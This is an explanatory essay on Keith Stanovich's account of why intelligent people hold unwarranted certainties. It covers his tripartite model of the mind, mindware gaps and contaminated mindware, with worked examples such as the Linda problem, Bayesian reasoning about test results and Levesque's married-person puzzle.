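# Stanovich's account of why intelligent people hold unwarranted certainties: the algorithmic mind, the reflective mind and mindware

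## Intelligence, rationality and the puzzle Stanovich set out to explain

Keith Stanovich is a psychologist and professor emeritus at the University of Toronto whose later work concerns the difference between intelligence and rationality. He set out to explain why people who score high on intelligence tests can hold false beliefs with great confidence. In *Rational and Irrational Thought*, a 2009 summary for general readers in Scientific American, Stanovich argued that most people are surprised "when smart people do foolish things" only because they assume that intelligence and rationality go together.

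He thinks the assumption is mostly wrong. In the account he developed with Richard West of James Madison University in Virginia, and later with Maggie Toplak of York University in Toronto, an intelligence test measures how much thinking a person can sustain, but not whether the person tends to notice when a problem calls for thought or has learned the rules needed to think about it well.

### Two kinds of rationality

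Psychologists who study judgment use "rational" in two senses. Epistemic rationality means holding beliefs, and degrees of confidence, that fit the evidence. Instrumental rationality means acting in the way that best serves one's goals, given one's beliefs. In *Interview with Keith Stanovich*, a 2009 interview with Coert Visser, Stanovich said more briefly that the two kinds concern "what is true and what to do", a summary he credited to the psychologist Ken Manktelow.

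A person can be rational in one sense but not the other. A man who buys bottled water because he wrongly believes his tap water is poisoned is acting sensibly given what he believes; his mistake is the belief. But people who act on inaccurate beliefs will usually fail to reach their goals as well. Being rational in either sense has little to do with being cold or pedantic. Stanovich told Visser that logic is only worthwhile if it helps people find out what is true or what to do, and that emotions often help with both.

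An unwarranted certainty is a failure of epistemic rationality because it exceeds what the evidence supports. Suppose a doctor's evidence makes a diagnosis about 70 percent likely and she is 99 percent sure of it. Whether or not the diagnosis turns out to be right, her certainty is unwarranted, and 70 percent confidence would have been rational. The excess confidence can also do practical harm, since a doctor who is already sure sees no point in ordering another test. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, list overconfidence among the epistemic failures, along with ignoring base rates (how common a thing is to begin with) and judging evidence in favour of one's own side. The instrumental failures they list include preferences that change with the wording of a choice, and putting too much weight on short-term rewards relative to long-term well-being.

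### What an intelligence test measures

In a typical intelligence test, people define words, repeat strings of digits, continue number series and complete abstract patterns. Test makers scale the results so that the average score is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to reason with unfamiliar material, from crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge built up over time. They also use the term "cognitive ability" for what the tests measure, and often use scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, to estimate it.

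Researchers measure how closely ability is related to other traits with a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. When r is 1, a person's score on one measure exactly predicts their score on the other. When r is 0, a straight-line prediction of one score from the other is no better than chance, and when r is negative, people with high scores on one measure tend to have low scores on the other. Squaring r gives the shared variance, which is the proportion of the differences between people on one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. An r of 0.3 means 9 percent shared variance, and an r of 0.7 means 49 percent.

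The difference is larger than it looks. If scores on both measures follow a bell curve, a person with an IQ of 130 has about one chance in forty of falling below the average on the other measure when the correlation is 0.7, and about one chance in four when it is 0.3.

Scores on most mental tests correlate positively with one another. Charles Spearman, the British psychologist who reported this in 1904, explained it by a general factor, g, that all the tests draw on to some degree. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a single capacity or a summary of many overlapping ones. The pattern, which they call the positive manifold, has held up for over a century, and Stanovich and West grant that cognitive processes independent of g are rarely found. If good judgment is a mental ability like the others, test scores should therefore predict it fairly well, and it would be surprising if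 they didn't.

In 2009, Stanovich put the correlation between intelligence and avoiding lazy thinking at 0.20 to 0.30, and between intelligence and having learned the relevant rules at 0.25 to 0.35. These correlations are low, equivalent to 4 to 12 percent of shared variance. Much of this research used university students, who have already been selected for ability, and a narrow range of ability reduces any correlation with it. Stanovich and West reply that statistical corrections for this still leave room for large discrepancies between intelligence and rationality.

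More recently, Stanovich has given higher numbers for some skills. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, a Beautiful Minds interview with the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, he put the correlation with intelligence at 0.45 to 0.55 for probabilistic and scientific reasoning and at 0.25 to 0.35 for avoiding overconfidence. He reported no correlation for myside bias, the tendency to favour an opinion one already holds. Intelligence seems to help a good deal with some tasks and hardly at all with others, and a theory has to explain this unevenness.

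Stanovich and West think the usual criticism of IQ tests, that they ignore empathy, motivation or social skill, concedes too much because it implies that the tests cover thinking itself. Stanovich also declined to follow the psychologists Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg, who speak of practical, creative or interpersonal intelligence. He argued that broadening the word "intelligence" only adds to the prestige of the IQ score, which is what most people associate with it.

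### The Linda problem

Stanovich and West took their measures of rational thinking from the heuristics-and-biases tradition, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman founded in the early 1970s. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. A bias, in this literature, is an error that people make repeatedly and in the same direction. Kahneman won the Nobel Prize in economics for this work in 2002, six years after Tversky's death. Stanovich often points out the irony that the prize went to research on a kind of good thinking that no standard intelligence test assesses.

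The tradition's most famous problem describes an imaginary woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 students at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. 85 percent picked the feminist bank teller.

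That answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Write T for "Linda is a bank teller" and F for "Linda is a feminist". Then

P(T) = P(T and F) + P(T and not F)

and since the last term cannot be less than zero, P(T and F) can never exceed P(T). Or picture a thousand women who fit the description. If 20 of them are bank tellers, and 15 of those 20 are feminists, the chances are 20 in a thousand for "bank teller" and 15 in a thousand for "feminist bank teller". Changing the numbers can make the two equal but can never reverse them, however well feminism suits Linda.

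The wrong answer tempts people because Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the description fit her better even as it narrows the possibilities. Tversky and Kahneman call this shortcut representativeness, which means judging how probable something is by how well it matches a type. They had one group rank eight statements about Linda by how closely she resembled the typical person each described, and other groups rank the same statements by probability. The average rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.98.

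Misreading the question seems to explain some of the students' error, but by no means all of it. Next to "bank teller and feminist", plain "bank teller" might suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist, and on that reading their answer breaks no rule. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking a new group to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they changed the plain statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, the error rate fell to 57 percent. Some psychologists still defend the majority, on the grounds that "probable" in ordinary talk can mean something closer to "plausible" and that listeners naturally assume the personality sketch is there for a reason. That defence is harder to apply to a version that didn't mention probability, in which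 students chose which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10 and 56 percent chose the feminist bank teller.

Education helped, but unevenly. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36 percent made the error on the rating scale. Yet 85 percent of 32 doctoral students in decision science at Stanford made it when they ranked the full list of eight statements, which mixed the two relevant ones with six others. These students certainly knew the rule. The groups were small and the tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people can know a rule without noticing that it applies. One student in the research accepted the rule when the experimenters explained it and then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

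### Type 1 and Type 2 processing

Stanovich explains errors like this one by distinguishing two types of mental processing. Type 1 processing runs automatically once triggered. Type 2 processing can keep a hypothetical separate from what a person believes is real, but this uses working memory, the limited capacity to keep information in mind. Readers automatically notice Linda's resemblance to a feminist, but to apply the conjunction rule they have to set her personality aside and think about all the bank tellers she might be. Evans and Stanovich (2013) argue in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* that Type 1 processing supplies a default response, which stands unless Type 2 processing intervenes.

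Popular accounts often call the two types of processing System 1 and System 2 and describe them as fast and slow. Stanovich told Kaufman that speed and effort usually accompany the distinction but do not define it. For example, a statistician may have practised the conjunction rule until it comes to mind automatically, so that the quick answer is correct. Stanovich also stressed that Type 1 processing is right in the vast majority of cases, and that researchers deliberately chose problems where it fails. The idea has been influential. His article with Jonathan Evans, a British psychologist of reasoning, was the second most cited paper of 2013 in any Sage journal, according to Social Science Space's *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024).

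### Dysrationalia and the research programme

Stanovich came to the study of rationality from the study of reading. He and West met in 1974 as graduate students at the University of Michigan, and for most of the next two decades they studied how children learn to recognise words. They had admired Kahneman and Tversky's papers since the 1970s, but discussed them over dinner rather than researching the subject themselves. Stanovich dates the change in their research to about 1990 (West, 2008, *SRCD Oral History Interview*). During a sabbatical in Cambridge the following year, he and West began to design tests of whether people could put their prior opinions aside and reason from the evidence.

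His background in reading research also explains the word "dysrationalia". Specialists commonly defined dyslexia as poor reading despite adequate intelligence. In *Dysrationalia*, Stanovich (1993) used the same form of definition to propose a new disability, the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. He offered it as a "demonstration proof". If this way of defining a disability was sound, specialists would have to accept dysrationalia too, and if they refused, they ought to think harder about the role of IQ in their definitions. In the same period, he and Linda Siegel, a colleague in Toronto, were arguing that it was a mistake to define reading disability by its distance from IQ. The term was meant to provoke and was never a clinical diagnosis, though popular accounts can miss this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Sense*, for example,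 introduces dysrationalia simply as a "disability" that Stanovich has named.

The evidence came from a series of studies in the late 1990s. Researchers on heuristics and biases had mostly studied how the typical person answers. To find out who gets the problems right, Stanovich and West gave university students many of the classic tasks and compared the results with SAT scores and questionnaires about thinking style. Stanovich's *Who Is Rational?* (1999) and a long joint article of 2000 brought the results together.

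In 2004 Stanovich published *The Robot's Rebellion*, which argues that people need rational thinking to pursue their own goals when these conflict with the "interests" of their genes and of the ideas they have picked up. *What intelligence tests miss* (2009) brought his argument about intelligence to a wide readership. The more technical *Rationality and the reflective mind* (2011), with some chapters co-written by West, explains in detail how he divides the mind into autonomous, algorithmic and reflective parts. Toplak, who had worked with both men on how readily people consider every possibility in a problem, joined them as co-author of *The rationality quotient* (2016), which presents their test of rational thinking, the CART. Stanovich's *The Bias That Divides Us* (2021) deals only with myside bias.

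## How the autonomous, algorithmic and reflective minds divide the work

Two people can be equally good at abstract reasoning and still differ in how often they do it. A theory with only two types of processing does not obviously account for that difference. In *Distinguishing the reflective, algorithmic, and autonomous minds* (2009), Stanovich therefore proposed dividing Type 2 processing into two levels. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to suppress a first response and sustain hypothetical thinking. The reflective mind consists of the goals, epistemic values and thinking dispositions that determine whether a person uses this capacity on a given occasion. Type 1 processing belongs to the autonomous mind.

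Stanovich uses the word "mind" loosely. He borrowed it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book *Kinds of Minds*, and Evans and Stanovich explain that it refers to levels of control rather than separate systems.

A reader who gets the Linda problem right still begins with the answer her autonomous mind supplies, "feminist bank teller". Most people accept that answer. This reader pauses, either because she habitually checks such answers or because she notices that the question is about probability. In Stanovich's terms, her reflective mind has initiated an override. Her algorithmic mind carries it out by holding back the first answer while she compares the two possibilities. The comparison also requires mindware, David Perkins's term for learned rules and strategies, in this case the conjunction rule. She then replaces her first answer with the result.

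### The autonomous mind

Type 1 processes run automatically, without needing input from higher levels of control. A fluent reader who sees the word "green" printed in red ink will read the word even if she is trying to name the ink's colour. Stanovich's own examples include some emotional responses, learning without awareness, associations practised until they are automatic, and the specialised mechanisms that evolutionary psychologists have proposed for particular problems. These have little in common apart from their autonomy, which is why he came to speak of an "autonomous set of systems" instead of a single System 1.

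In the model, people differ much less in their autonomous minds than in their algorithmic and reflective minds. Kaufman questioned a similar claim in the Beautiful Minds interview. His own research had found that differences in implicit learning, a Type 1 process, predicted openness to experience and artistic creativity. Stanovich agreed that most Type 1 responses are sound but did not address individual differences. Kaufman's finding concerns creativity, so it does not contradict the model's account of reasoning errors, but it does suggest that people's autonomous minds differ more than the model implies.

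### Why speed and effort do not define the types

In the 1990s, several researchers published lists of the properties that different theories had assigned to the two types of processing. In these lists, Type 1 processing was fast, unconscious, associative and effortless, and Type 2 processing was slow, conscious, rule-based and effortful. Critics then treated the lists as definitions. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer, for example, took six such pairs of properties, which can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and argued that only two of these combinations would occur if the properties always went together.

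Evans and Stanovich accept that the properties do not always occur together. Type 2 thinking can be quick and casual, for instance. But they know of no theorist who claimed that all the properties must occur together, and they point out that a single property is enough to separate the types if it is always present in one and always absent from the other. They choose autonomy for Type 1 processing and cognitive decoupling for Type 2. Cognitive decoupling is the ability to keep a supposition separate from one's representation of the actual world while reasoning with it. Stanovich and Toplak (2012) had made the same case in *Defining features versus incidental correlates of type 1 and type 2 processing*.

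This definition explains why Type 2 processing is usually slow and tiring. Decoupling uses working memory, so a person can do only a little of it at once.

Under the narrower definition, however, speed is only a correlate, so a fast answer doesn't prove that Type 1 processing produced it. Researchers have to look for other evidence, such as whether people do worse when a second task occupies their working memory. The psychologist Wim De Neys tried this with the Linda problem, and correct answers fell sharply when people had to keep something else in memory at the same time.

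### Decoupling and pretend play

Stanovich took the idea of decoupling from the developmental psychologist Alan Leslie, who had used it to explain how small children can pretend. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone knows that it is a banana. If she added "this is a telephone" to her other beliefs, she might conclude that telephones are good to eat. Leslie called this kind of confusion representational abuse.

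Leslie proposed that the child copies her primary representation, the ordinary one of the object in front of her, and disconnects the copy from the world. She can then change this copy, the secondary representation, without changing what she knows about bananas. *Cognitive constraints and lexicogrammatical variability in ASD*, a paper on language in autism, describes the three mechanisms in Leslie's theory. The "expression raiser" makes the disconnected copy, the "manipulator" works it into the pretend scene, and the "interpreter" links the scene back to the real situation, so that the child picks up the real banana and talks into it.

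An adult does something similar when she wonders whether to take a job in another city. She supposes that she has taken it and works out the rent and the commute, without ever believing that she has moved. She can then drop the supposition and keep the conclusion she reached.

Leslie thinks that pretending involves metarepresentation, meaning that the child represents somebody's attitude to an idea ("Mum is pretending that this is a telephone") as well as the idea itself. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich think this is unnecessary. In their account, pretend thoughts can have the same form as beliefs, and the mind keeps the two apart by storing pretend thoughts in a temporary workspace called the Possible World Box. *The Red Spots Are Now Lava, We Shouldn't Step on Them*, a study of pretend play, supports Leslie's view on the grounds that children seem to understand that pretending involves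 mental states. Stanovich's model probably doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only that people can keep suppositions separate from beliefs.

Decoupling is mentally demanding because a person has to keep it up for as long as the simulation lasts, while the real world keeps drawing her attention. Stanovich suggested an evolutionary reason for this in Beautiful Minds. Early humans who got lost in imagined situations would have been in danger, so evolution made representations of the real world especially salient and somewhat unpleasant to ignore. This explanation is plausible but hard to test.

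He also conjectured that tests of fluid intelligence mainly measure the ability to sustain decoupled simulations. A typical item is a grid of patterns with the last one missing. To solve it, a person might suppose that each row adds one line to the shape, keep that rule in mind while checking it against the second row, and try another if it fails. In harder items, she has to keep track of several possible rules at once.

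The main evidence for the conjecture is that working memory capacity correlates strongly with fluid intelligence. *Individual differences in strategy use and performance during fault diagnosis*, a study of how people find faults in systems, also cites work by Shipstead and colleagues in support of the conjecture. This evidence fits the conjecture but doesn't establish it, because someone who can hold more of a puzzle in mind would do better on tests of both working memory and fluid intelligence, whether or not keeping suppositions apart from reality is the difficult part.

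### Maximal and typical performance

The argument for separating the reflective mind from the algorithmic mind starts from two ways psychologists test people. Tests of maximal performance measure how well people can do on a clearly defined task when they try their hardest, while measures of typical performance show what people do when nobody has told them what the situation requires.

Intelligence tests measure maximal performance. The examiner tells people to do their best, the instructions leave little doubt about what each question means, and the wrong answers are usually not very tempting. Test-takers don't have to work out for themselves that they need to think hard. The Linda problem differs in all these respects, since readers have to decide for themselves what kind of question it is, and a wrong answer is tempting.

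The philosopher Cathal Woods, in a 2012 review of *Rationality and the reflective mind* for the journal Informal Logic, illustrates the contrast with this argument: all living things need water; roses need water; so roses are living things. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. The same reasoning would show that tables are cats, because all cats have legs and tables have legs. The roses argument would suit a test of critical thinking, because people have to set aside what they know about roses to judge it correctly. An intelligence test would more likely replace the roses, living things and water with As, Bs and Cs, so that people have no knowledge to set aside.

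Thinking dispositions, by contrast, concern typical performance. Evans and Stanovich list several, including the tendency to collect information before making up one's mind, to look for other points of view, to think about future consequences before acting, and to hold opinions only as strongly as the evidence warrants. Most adults can do these things, but many rarely do. The fault diagnosis study describes fluid intelligence as the capability for hypothetical thinking and dispositions as the propensity to engage in it.

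Some of the best evidence for the split comes from experiments that vary the instructions. People often reject a valid inference because they don't believe the "if ... then" statement it starts from. Jonathan Evans and four colleagues found in 2010 that participants of higher ability suppressed this belief bias only when the experimenters specifically told them to reason logically and draw necessary conclusions. If capacity were all that mattered, the abler participants should have had an advantage under ordinary instructions too. The result suggests that they were able to set their beliefs aside but didn't think to, or saw no reason to.

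Stanovich also relies on studies that control for intelligence and find that dispositions still predict performance on reasoning tasks. In 2011 he called this evidence "substantial and growing". But as Woods notes, he acknowledged that the results for dispositions largely parallel those for intelligence, so ability and disposition are easier to separate in the theory than in the data. The case for two levels rests partly on the conceptual difference between being able to do something and tending to do it. The handbook chapter *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019) presents the model again and similarly argues that intelligence and rationality are separate because they occupy different places in it.

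### Jack, Anne and George

A puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque shows the difference between capacity and tendency. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. People must say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person, choosing from "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

According to Stanovich's Scientific American article, more than 80 percent of people choose "cannot be determined", but the correct answer is "yes". Anne is the only person whose marital status is unknown. If she is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

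The same reasoning works in symbols. Write J, A and G for "Jack is married", "Anne is married" and "George is married". A married person is looking at an unmarried person if

(J and not A) or (A and not G)

is true. Since J is true and G is false, this reduces to "not A, or A", which is true whatever Anne's status. In the University of Toronto's worked solution, the answer is likewise "yes" even though it remains unknown which married person is looking at which single one. That is probably part of the difficulty. People are used to answering "is somebody doing this?" by finding the somebody, and here they can't.

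Even people who have reason to be suspicious of the puzzle usually get it wrong. A Guardian column, reposted as Lifewire's *The Logic Question Almost Everyone Gets Wrong*, attracted more than 200,000 answers. About 68 percent were "cannot be determined", 28 percent were "yes" and 5 percent were "no". Readers of a puzzle column are not a representative sample, which may be why their results were somewhat better than Stanovich's figure.

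The puzzle can be solved by considering every possibility, which Stanovich calls fully disjunctive reasoning. This takes no specialist knowledge, and each of the two cases is easy. Most people manage it when told to consider all the possibilities, or when the option "cannot be determined" is missing. Leaving out that option is a strong hint that the question has a definite answer, and it also makes a lucky guess more likely. Even so, people who succeed once they know what to do clearly had the capacity before but lacked the tendency to use it.

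Toplak, West and Stanovich found that people with high IQs were only slightly more likely than others to reason disjunctively without prompting. Stanovich and West include disjunctive reasoning among the tasks that correlate at about 0.20 to 0.35 with intelligence. An intelligence test would not normally detect people's failure to reason this way unprompted, because its instructions would prompt them.

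### Serial associative cognition

Someone who answers "cannot be determined" may still have thought carefully. She may note that Jack is married, that George isn't and that the puzzle doesn't give Anne's marital status, and conclude that the answer depends on Anne. But she reasons with Anne's status left unknown, and never works through the case where Anne is married and then the case where she isn't.

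Stanovich calls this serial associative cognition with a focal bias. The thinking is serial because it goes one step at a time, and associative because each thought suggests the next. The focal bias is the tendency to stay with the first model that comes to mind, usually the one that takes the least effort to build. People can therefore be cognitive misers even when they are concentrating. This kind of thinking counts as Type 2 processing because it needs attention and working memory, but it involves much less decoupling than a full simulation because the person treats her first model as the way things are.

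The wording of a problem often supplies the first model. A shopper who reads that minced beef is 80 percent lean may think for some time about whether that is lean enough, but never consider that the beef is 20 percent fat. Stanovich therefore gives the reflective mind another function besides initiating the override of a Type 1 response. It can also interrupt thinking that is stuck on one model, so that the person starts again from a different model or works through the alternatives properly.

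It is hard to show that a particular error came about in this way. In a well-known problem by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because a 7 with an A on its back would break the rule, but only about 10 percent of people choose it. Most choose A alone, or A and 3. When researchers ask why, people who chose A and 3 defend their choice by appealing to the logic of the task.

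So these people do think about the rule. They might have reasoned from too simple a model, one in which the rule is true, without imagining that it is false. But Evans and Stanovich say that researchers often attribute the choice to an intuitive preference for the cards the rule mentions, which people justify afterwards. Either process can lead to the same answer and much the same explanation.

### Is the reflective mind a mechanism or a label?

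Critics have asked whether the reflective mind explains anything in the theory, or whether it is just a name for the fact that some people stop and think more than others. Woods raises this doubt in several forms. He argues that Stanovich seems to assign a function to the algorithmic mind whenever intelligence tests measure it, and that this groups arithmetic and logic with something very different, the control of attention. Woods thinks the control of attention might belong with the reflective mind or in a category of its own.

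Stanovich and Woods disagree most clearly about "executive function", psychologists' term for the control of one's own thought and action. Stanovich thinks the name misdescribes the tests. The examiner tells people exactly what to do, so the tests measure how well they can sustain an override, not whether they would have initiated one. Woods replies that sustaining an override may just be initiating it repeatedly. An examiner can get people started, but they still have to decide to carry on despite boredom and fatigue. If Woods is right, even an intelligence test draws on the reflective mind to some extent, and the boundary between the algorithmic and reflective minds is less sharp than Stanovich suggests.

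Woods also sees a possible regress. If noticing the need for an override is itself a deliberate act, something must have prompted the person to deliberate about that, and so on without end. If the person notices the need automatically, the regress stops, but then the most important step in reflective thinking is a Type 1 process. According to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), Newell, Lagnado and Shanks have raised much the same difficulty: people who need analysis to detect a problem can't wait until they have detected it to start analysing.

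The most likely solution is that detection is at least partly automatic. Evans and Stanovich cite evidence that people are less likely to rethink a first answer that feels right, even on tasks where their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. A feeling of doubt could then start an override without prior deliberation. *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback* (2026) proposes another trigger, with Type 2 control taking over when Type 1 processing cannot resolve a conflict, for example between what a person perceives and what she has learned through language. These proposals avoid the regress, but they mean that the reflective mind depends on automatic signals and cannot be purely Type 2 processing.

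Evans and Stanovich answer doubts about whether the reflective mind is real by saying that it consists of high-level goals and epistemic values that regulate behaviour in a general way, and that artificial intelligence researchers commonly build such goal states into their agents. Larue, Hough and Juvina (2018) have since described a model with all three levels, in which the reflective level starts decoupling and the algorithmic level carries it out. The division therefore seems coherent, though people's minds might still work differently.

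Stanovich also doesn't regard the reflective mind as a single ability. He and West call its dispositions "multifarious" and doubt that any one kind of test item could measure them all the way pattern puzzles measure fluid intelligence. But Woods has a point that some dispositions are hard to tell from mindware. A person who always gathers evidence before deciding may be careful by temperament, or she may be following a rule a teacher taught her.

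Because the dispositions are so varied, attributing a wrong answer to someone's reflective mind explains very little if that answer is the only evidence about her dispositions. Stanovich and his colleagues avoid this circularity by measuring dispositions separately, usually with questionnaires. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, describe one such questionnaire, on actively open-minded thinking, as a strong predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks. It is much less clear how such a general disposition leads someone to stop at one question and not at the next.

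## Mindware: missing rules and harmful beliefs

A person can distrust her first answer, think hard about a problem and still get it wrong because she never learned the rule it requires. In Scientific American, Stanovich treated this as a separate cause of dysrationalia, calling lazy thinking a processing problem and missing rules a content problem. Such rules are part of mindware, a term coined by Perkins, a cognitive scientist at Harvard. Stanovich uses "mindware gap" to mean the lack of a rule that a problem requires.

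What people learn can also make their thinking worse. A man who has studied astrology has plenty of rules for predicting how others will behave, but the rules don't work. Stanovich and West group helpful and harmful learning together as "crystallised rationality", by analogy with crystallised intelligence. They call the helpful part "crystallised facilitators" and the harmful part "crystallised inhibitors", which Stanovich more often calls "contaminated mindware".

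### A positive test result

Some of the clearest examples of mindware gaps come from probability. Suppose that 1 percent of the people a clinic screens have a certain cancer. The test detects the cancer in 99.5 percent of those who have it, and gives a false positive in 0.5 percent of those who don't. If a woman tests positive, her chance of having the cancer is about 67 percent, though it is easy to assume that it is 99.5 percent.

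Counting people makes this easier to see. Of 20,000 people, 200 have the cancer, and 199 of them test positive. The other 19,800 are healthy, but 0.5 percent of them, or 99 people, test positive too. Of the 298 people who test positive, 199 have the cancer, a proportion of about 0.67.

Bayes' theorem is the general rule behind this calculation. Write H for the hypothesis that the woman has cancer and E for the evidence, her positive result. P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. The theorem states that

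P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

With the clinic's numbers, this is

(0.995 × 0.01) / (0.995 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 0.99) = 0.00995 / 0.0149 ≈ 0.67

Stanovich's own example has a rarer disease and a worse test. One person in 1,000 has "XYZ syndrome", and the test never misses a case but gives a false positive in 5 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 50 of the 999 who are healthy will test positive along with the one who is ill, so someone who tests positive has about a one in 51 chance of being ill, or 2 percent. The most common answer is 95 percent. People who give it have probably subtracted the false positive rate from 100, which gives the chance that a healthy person tests negative.

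### The likelihood ratio

The same theorem is easier to use with odds. A probability of 1 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 99. To update the odds on a hypothesis, multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

likelihood ratio = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

For the cancer test, this ratio is 0.995/0.005, or 199. Odds of 1 to 99 become 199 to 99, or about 2 to 1, which is the 67 percent from before. For XYZ syndrome, the ratio is 1/0.05, or 20, and odds of 1 to 999 become 20 to 999. The positive result makes the disease about twenty times as likely, but it remains improbable because it was so unlikely to begin with.

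When the ratio is 1, the evidence leaves the odds unchanged, however well it seems to fit. Suppose a horoscope predicts tension with a colleague, and tension follows. This would support astrology only if tension were less likely when astrology is false, but most people have some tension at work in most weeks anyway. People often make the mistake of asking how well the evidence fits their hypothesis but not how probable it would be if they were wrong.

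Stanovich's example of a medical trial shows the mistake. Of 275 patients who received a new treatment, 200 improved. Of 65 who didn't receive it, 50 improved. Most people conclude that the treatment works, because 200 is a large number and 73 percent of treated patients got better. But 77 percent of the untreated patients got better, so the trial gives no reason to think that the treatment helped.

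Such mistakes can do serious damage outside the laboratory. Kaj Sotala's *A Taxonomy of Bias* (2010), a summary of part of Stanovich's book *What intelligence tests miss*, describes a paediatrician who testified in court that the odds against two infants in the same family dying of sudden infant death syndrome were 73 million to 1. The paediatrician had squared the odds for a single death, treating the two deaths as unrelated even though siblings share their genes and their home. Even a correct figure would not have been enough, because a mother murdering two of her babies is also extremely rare, and the jury had to compare the two explanations.

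Another of Stanovich's cases is facilitated communication, in which a helper supported a nonspeaking child's hand while the child typed. Parents and teachers saw fluent messages and concluded that the children were writing them. They did not ask how likely such messages would be if the helpers were unknowingly guiding the children's hands. Researchers later tested this by showing the child and the helper different pictures, and the typed word named the picture the helper had seen.

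### Who has the rules, and whether teaching helps

Stanovich expected mindware gaps to correlate somewhat with intelligence, since they often come from a lack of education, and education tends to raise IQ scores. But many people learn about probability and scientific reasoning late, if at all, and an intelligent person can go through school without learning about base rates or control groups. This fits the uneven correlations he has reported.

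When people lack a rule because nobody taught it to them, experiments suggest that teaching it helps. In a study published in 1991, Geoffrey Fong and Richard Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are a better guide than small ones. Some learned it through examples from sport and others through examples from ability testing. People tested immediately used the rule about equally well in either area. After two weeks, people did better in the area they had trained in, but they still did better in the other area than people with no training.

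Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session with a computer game or a video reduced several biases, and that much of the improvement remained at least two months later. The games, which gave players practice and feedback on their own errors, were more effective than the videos. The follow-up tests covered the same biases as the training, so the results are better evidence that the lessons last than that people use them in daily life.

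According to Sotala, Stanovich's concept of mindware includes "strategic mindware" as well as teachable facts. Strategic mindware is the habit of engaging the reflective mind, which Stanovich elsewhere calls a thinking disposition. One measure of it is the Matching Familiar Figures Test, in which people look for the exact match to a picture among six similar ones. Reflective people take longer and make fewer errors. Stanovich classifies the same habits as both mindware and dispositions, which makes it harder to answer Woods's complaint that some dispositions are difficult to tell from mindware.

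### Contaminated mindware

*Contaminated Mindware* (2016), a chapter in the book that presents the CART, defines contaminated mindware as acquired mindware that directly causes irrational actions and so thwarts people's goals. The CART has four subtests for it, covering superstitious thinking, antiscience attitudes, conspiracy beliefs and dysfunctional personal beliefs. Sotala's summary of the earlier book adds the condition that contaminated mindware resists critical evaluation.

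Such beliefs are common. *Ghosts, aliens and Sasquatch* (UBC News, 2025) reports a national survey by the sociologists Tony Silva and Emily Huddart, which found that nearly half of Canadians believe in at least one paranormal phenomenon and about a third agree that spirits can haunt places. In his interview with Visser, Stanovich argued that these beliefs also harm people who don't share them. Police departments have hired psychics, jurors have used astrology to reach verdicts, and banks have chosen staff by handwriting analysis, despite extensive evidence that it doesn't work.

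A missing rule and a harmful belief often occur together. In the 1980s, some psychotherapists came to believe they could uncover repressed memories of childhood sexual abuse. During therapy, patients who had previously had no such memories described elaborate satanic rituals, and the therapists took the descriptions as proof. Courts convicted several people as a result. The therapists had a mindware gap, since they didn't look for independent evidence or consider that therapy itself might produce the memories. They also held a harmful belief, a theory learned from their colleagues, and without it they would not have looked for the memories.

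### How beliefs spread without helping the believer

Stanovich uses the idea of the meme to explain why people acquire beliefs that harm them. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the meme in 1976 as a cultural counterpart of the gene. A gene that gets copied can become common without benefiting the animal that carries it, and Stanovich thinks the same is true of beliefs. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who fails to pass it on is false and useless to its readers, but people copy it because of the threat.

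Stanovich holds that beliefs spread for several reasons. Many spread because they are useful to the people who hold them. Others spread because they fit tendencies people are born with, and some encourage believers to have large families, whose children then learn the belief at home. He regards these explanations as fairly uncontroversial. His more distinctive claim is that a belief can also persist solely because it has features that get it copied or protect it from criticism.

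Some of these features make a belief hard to evaluate. *Mindware*, an article on critical thinking in everyday life, quotes Stanovich's examples: threats of punishment for questioning the belief, promises of reward for unquestioning faith, and claims that no observation could refute. Sotala adds beliefs that are too dangerous to test. Some groups that practise female genital mutilation believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth, and few parents would risk testing this.

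In Beautiful Minds, Stanovich advised people to be especially sceptical of beliefs they absorbed from parents, relatives and peers when they were young, because they could not yet evaluate them. Intelligence that develops later cannot protect people at that stage, so as adults they have to go back and examine beliefs they may never have noticed acquiring.

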